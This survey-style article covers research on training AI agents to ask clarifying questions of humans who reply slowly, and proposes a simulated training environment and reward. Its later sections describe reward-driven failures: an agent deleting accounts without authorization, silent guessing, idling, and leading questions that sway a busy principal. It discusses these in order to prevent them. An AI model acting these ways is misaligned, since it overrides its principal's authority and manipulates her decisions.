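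The reward also discourages batching, because the simulated person credits each message with at most one blocker. Four questions sent separately earn 2.2, while one message containing all four earns 0.55, even though sending them separately takes far longer with a slow principal.

Models can also learn to ask questions from examples, without reinforcement learning. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) trained a programming model on examples of good clarifying questions. On problems that needed clarification, the model asked questions in 63.6% of its responses. Its rate of good questions was 51.9%, more than double the rate of the comparison models, and it still wrote code about as well as they did.

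### Spending a limited number of requests

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained to work within a budget for help. The agent did simulated household tasks, such as finding a toy that someone might have moved. At each step it could act alone or request help, which in the main experiment came from a better-trained model.

The method has three phases:

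1. The researchers run 1,000 training tasks with help requested at random, at rates from never to every step. They record what each situation led to, and train a model to estimate the chance of success from any point.
2. They set a price for each request and calculate the best policy from these records. The policy requests help when the increase in the chance of success is greater than the price multiplied by the expected number of extra requests. If the policy exceeds the budget, they raise the price and recalculate, which takes minutes and needs no new runs.
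3. They train a language model to copy the policy's decisions.

The table shows results on the harder of two sets of tasks.

| When the agent requests help | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 |
| At random, in 10% of situations | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| When its chance of success looks low | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, high price | 47.5% | 0.4 |
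| Trained policy, medium price | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Trained policy, low price | 60.0% | 2.2 |

With the medium penalty per request, the agent's total was within two tasks, out of 40, of the total for the policy that always requested help, and it made about an eighth as many requests. Requesting help whenever success looked unlikely did worse than requesting it at random. Help got the agent out of a difficult situation, but the agent then took over, got stuck again and made another request, so a good policy has to consider what happens after the help arrives.

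Min and colleagues also found that the agent needs practice in situations the ideal policy would avoid. In training tasks where the ideal policy led somewhere their records didn't cover, an agent trained on every recorded situation succeeded 49% of the time and made 0.8 requests per task. One trained only on the ideal paths succeeded 29% of the time and made 3.4 requests per task. An agent with a slow principal similarly needs practice recovering from a missed contact window.

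Penalizing each request for help could suit slow principals, because the penalty could include the wait. A company could then recalculate the policy for a manager who replies twice a day without collecting new data, as long as its records showed what the agent could do while waiting. But the helpers in this experiment were models and search programs that responded immediately. Each request also brought help with only one step, whereas a manager's merging rule stays useful for the rest of the job.

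### Learning when the agent knows enough

An agent that has learned to ask questions must also learn when to stop. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. Its main test used simulated doctor-patient interviews based on 1,233 diagnosis problems.

After every answer, the researchers measured how often a separate model could make the right diagnosis from the conversation so far. When a single answer raised that model's success rate by at least 50 points, they labeled the conversation up to that point "stop". They then replaced the last question and answer with a less useful pair that brought the success rate below 30%, and labeled the new version "continue". Another model wrote an explanation for each label. The researchers then trained a small model on the conversations, explanations and labels.

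The pairs matter because the two conversations have the same length and differ only in the information they contain. A model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop as conversations got longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs tended to stop once the patient had given the crucial information, and its diagnoses were more accurate than when it stopped after a fixed number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin diseases, which the training had not covered, but there the untrained model and the model trained on ordinary examples both did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

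The case for adding written explanations is weaker. On 102 new conversations, the model trained on pairs without explanations labeled 84.9% correctly, compared with 66.3% for the full version. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations still helped the model form more general internal representations, but their evidence is a test with about 30 conversations and wide margins of error.

Similar pairs could teach an agent about delay. In one version, the records agent discovers the duplicate accounts at 16:45 and should send its question before the manager's 17:00 reading. In the other, it discovers them at 17:05 and can keep the question to improve overnight. The versions would otherwise be identical, so the agent could choose correctly only by paying attention to the time.

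### Rewarding the later effects of a reply

Wu and colleagues trained a model to consider how a conversation would continue. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model play out several versions of the next few turns. The training favors replies whose conversations have higher average scores. The score combines success at the task, a penalty for length, and an AI judge's rating of how interactive the conversation was.

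The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained by repeatedly comparing pairs of new replies.

| Measure | Original | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Similarity of a document to the user's goal | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The researchers also had 201 people write documents with one of the three models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original. Some complained that it asked for information they had already given.

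The model had also become too ready to ask. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. A needless question delays a chat by a few seconds, but it might delay work overnight if the manager replies twice a day.

Looking ahead is the right approach when principals are slow, because the value of a question depends on what the agent does before and after the reply. But this reward measures length in words rather than hours, and it increases with interactivity, which a busy manager doesn't want.

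### Separating the search for gaps from the work

An agent focused on a task may overlook what its instructions leave out. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents. One edits code, and the other reads the record of that work and looks for missing information. They did not train either agent.

On code repairs with incomplete instructions, the pair, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 69.4% of tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could ask questions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the study, reports that Sonnet solved 70.4% with full instructions and 54.8% when it could not ask.

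The pair asked questions on 69% of tasks, three for each. On the tasks where it did not ask, it did almost as well as an agent that could not ask, so questions on those tasks were probably unnecessary. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair solved the same share of tasks but asked questions on 87% of them, nearly nine for each.

Using two agents also moved questions earlier. A single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 42% early and 43% in the middle. Even the middle may be too late for a principal who reads messages at fixed times, so the second agent should study the material before the first one starts.

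*CONTRA* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions. With a limit of five questions, CONTRA scored higher with all four models it tested.

Training could use the same division, as Deng and colleagues did with their small question-asking model. A company might be able to train one such model to question slow principals and pair it with whatever agent does the work.

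Better instructions can also help, though their effect depends on the harness. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) added a question tool and detailed instructions about asking to several commercial harnesses. The share of HiL-Bench tasks solved rose from 7% to 53% for OpenAI's Codex, but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code. Some of the instructions were extreme, such as one telling the agent that it would fail if it did not ask and another forbidding it to infer answers from the existing code. Such rules suit a benchmark in which every gap needs a question, but in most workplaces they would make an agent ask too many questions.

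### What immediate answers cannot teach

None of these methods trained an agent with a person who replies late or not at all. If a simulated user answers at once, sending four questions separately takes no longer than sending them together. The agent also never has to find other work, decide how long to wait, or act on a default because no answer came. Training can't favor the behavior that works better with a slow principal if it earns the same reward as the alternative.

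The closest work either studies waiting for machines rather than people, or does not train the agent. *Learning to Wait* (2025) had agents predict how long computer operations would take, using their general knowledge and feedback from earlier attempts. The agents improved with experience, which suggests that a model can learn about delays. But the delays in that study followed a smooth statistical curve, whereas people often answer within minutes or disappear for hours. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* shows that models can, without extra training, use information that arrives while they are reasoning. If so, training can concentrate on what to ask and what to do before the answer comes.

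The model by Wang and colleagues could supply correct answers for simple training examples, but they have not used it to train a language model. No one seems to have published work on training agents with delayed or missing human replies.

### A proposed training environment

The following design is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. It uses the same kind of simulated clock as the proposed test. The agent can take six actions:

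| Action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Ask | The message goes out now, and the principal sees it when she next reads messages |
| Add to batch | The agent stores a question and can edit or drop it before sending |
| Attach a default | The agent adds an action and a deadline to a question |
| Continue | The agent does some work, and the program records which open questions that work depends on |
| Wait | The clock moves to the next reply or deadline |
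| Withdraw | The question disappears, at no cost if the principal has not read it |

Each training run should draw a new principal at random. She might reply after a fixed delay, at set times, or irregularly, with typical delays from a minute to two days. She might miss up to 40% of messages, answer only the first question in a batch, or write only when she objects. The agent should do several jobs in a row for the same principal so it can learn her habits.

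The reward subtracts four costs from the value of the work:

**reward = value of correct work − delay − human time − rework − unauthorized loss**

Suppose a correct job is worth $500 and each hour until it is finished costs $10. The manager's time costs $2 a minute. Each message that interrupts her takes five minutes and each decision takes one, so a single question costs $12, as in earlier examples. Rework costs only $5 an hour, for computing and cleanup, because the reward already includes the cost of delay.

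#### Two episodes

The records agent has 20 hours of work and starts just after the manager's 09:00 reading. Merging duplicates takes four of those hours, and dealing with inactive accounts takes two. The remaining 14 hours are independent work.

In the first episode, the agent looks through the records and finds both gaps by 10:00. It adds the two questions to a batch. The default for duplicates is to keep the accounts separate, and no default deletes anything. The agent sends the batch at 16:45 and continues with work that doesn't depend on the answers. The manager answers both questions at 17:00, and the agent finishes at 05:00.

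In the second, the agent starts by merging every pair with the same email address. At 17:05 it reaches the inactive accounts, asks what to do with them and mentions its merging rule. At 03:00 it runs out of work that doesn't depend on the answer, and waits. At 09:00 the manager answers the question and corrects the rule. The agent spends four hours redoing the merges and two on the inactive accounts, and finishes at 15:00.

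| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correct work | $500 | $500 |
| Delay | −$200 (20 hours) | −$300 (30 hours) |
| Human time | −$14 (7 minutes) | −$14 (7 minutes) |
| Rework | None | −$20 (4 hours) |
| Unauthorized loss | None | None |
| **Reward** | **$286** | **$166** |

A reward for finished work alone would treat the two episodes as equal.

Suppose a third agent guesses the right merging rule and deletes the inactive accounts without asking any questions. If the manager would have chosen deletion, the work is correct and finished at 05:00. Without the last charge, this agent would earn $300, the highest reward of the three. That charge therefore has to apply to the unauthorized act itself, even when the guess is right, and it must be larger than anything the agent could save by not asking. Here, $10,000 would be enough. For an authorized action that can't be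 undone, such as sending a routine email, the agent should be charged only for the harm it causes.

The program can detect such acts with the before-and-after checks that Ji and colleagues use. Ji and colleagues also separate questions from refusals, postponements and empty responses, so a training program could reward a useful question without rewarding an agent for doing nothing.

A remaining difficulty is that a question sent at 16:45 may not help until 05:00, after hundreds of other actions. The program could copy the simulation at 16:45 and continue it several times with the message and several times without it. The average difference in reward would measure the message's value. The idea of playing out future turns comes from Wu and colleagues, but this method compares hours and costs instead of a few turns of conversation.

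### How training can go wrong

An agent learns whatever earns the reward, so a mistake in the prices or the simulated principal can teach it a bad habit.

#### Silent guessing

If the penalty for asking is too high, the agent learns to guess. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people over several days, gives the robot a reward of 1 for correctly staying silent and −1 for missing a necessary question. A question earns 1 − *c* if it was necessary and −*c* if it wasn't, where *c* is the penalty for asking. The robot should then ask only if the chance that the question is necessary exceeds (1 + *c*)/3. That is 40% when *c* is 0.2 and 60% when *c* is 0.8. When *c* is 2, it should never ask.

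If questions become rarer during training while the number of wrong guesses rises or stays the same, the penalty for asking may be too high. In the experiment by Min and colleagues, the highest penalty cut requests to 0.4 per task and success to 47.5%, although they blame most of the failures at that setting on invalid actions by the small model. They adjust the penalty until the agent makes the intended number of requests. This worked with AI helpers, but nobody seems to have tried it with slow human replies. Developers should also test the agent with immediate answers and no penalty for asking. If it still doesn't ask about gaps that only the principal can fill, the penalty isn't the only problem.

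#### Idling

If the cost of delay is set too low in training, an agent may learn to send a question and wait, even when it could do other work. Suppose it could act on a reversible guess that is 80% likely to be right. If delay costs *w* dollars an hour and the other prices above stay the same, waiting costs *w* and acting costs 0.2 × (*w* + 5). The agent would learn to wait if *w* is below $1.25, because waiting is then cheaper.

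Developers can spot this by counting the hours an agent spends waiting when it still has work that doesn't depend on the answer. The remedy is to weight delay in training by how much it actually harms the principal, and to include many tasks that give the agent other work to do while it waits. This remedy is untested in training with human replies.

#### Question spam

If training penalizes questions too little, the agent asks about everything, and the share of useful questions falls. It even asks about instructions that were already clear, as the model trained by Wu and colleagues did. The HiL-Bench experiment added a small penalty for each useless question, and the share of useful questions rose. But every task in that benchmark has gaps, so the model never practiced doing a clear task without asking. Adding tasks without gaps should help. CaRT indirectly supports this, since it used paired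 conversations to teach a model when to stop asking.

An agent penalized only for each message it sends may put 30 questions in one message, while an agent penalized only for each question has no reason to combine them. The proposed reward penalizes both messages and questions, but nobody has tested that combination.

#### Leading questions

An agent may finish sooner when the principal agrees with it, so it could learn to recommend the quickest option, leave out inconvenient ones, or present a default as if the decision were already made. The principal would accept more of its recommendations, but the work wouldn't get any closer to what she wanted.

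To prevent this, the training program should give the simulated principal a hidden preference and judge the result against it, whether or not she approved the plan. Deng and colleagues score questions against the user's true goal, which partly tests this remedy. The simulated principal must also be as easy to sway as a busy person, so in some runs she should pick a listed option even though the right one is missing. The program can then ask a second copy of her the same question in neutral words and penalize the agent if the answer changes. Neither the easily swayed principal nor the neutral rewording seems to have been tested.

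#### Habits that fit one simulated user

A model trained with a simulated user can learn that user's quirks instead of how to ask people questions. The strict simulated user that Deng and colleagues chose avoids one such quirk because it doesn't reward vague questions.

The reward can cause the same problem. Deng and colleagues trained all their versions on a simulated shop, then tested them on the shop and on an airline. Training on an AI judge's ratings of question quality raised success in the shop from 16.5% to 18.3%, as much as their own reward did. But it cut success at the airline from 14.3% to 8.0%, while their reward raised it to 17.3%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks, but testing only in the shop would have shown no difference between the two rewards.

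The remedy is to vary the simulated principals and reserve some types for the final test. For example, an agent could train with fixed delays and irregular replies, then be tested with a manager who reads messages twice a day. Researchers have tested transfer to new subjects and tasks, but not to new patterns of reply. They should also test the agent with real people, as Wu and colleagues did. Participants in that experiment were writing documents in live conversations, so it does not show how a trained agent would fare with a manager who is away until 17:00.
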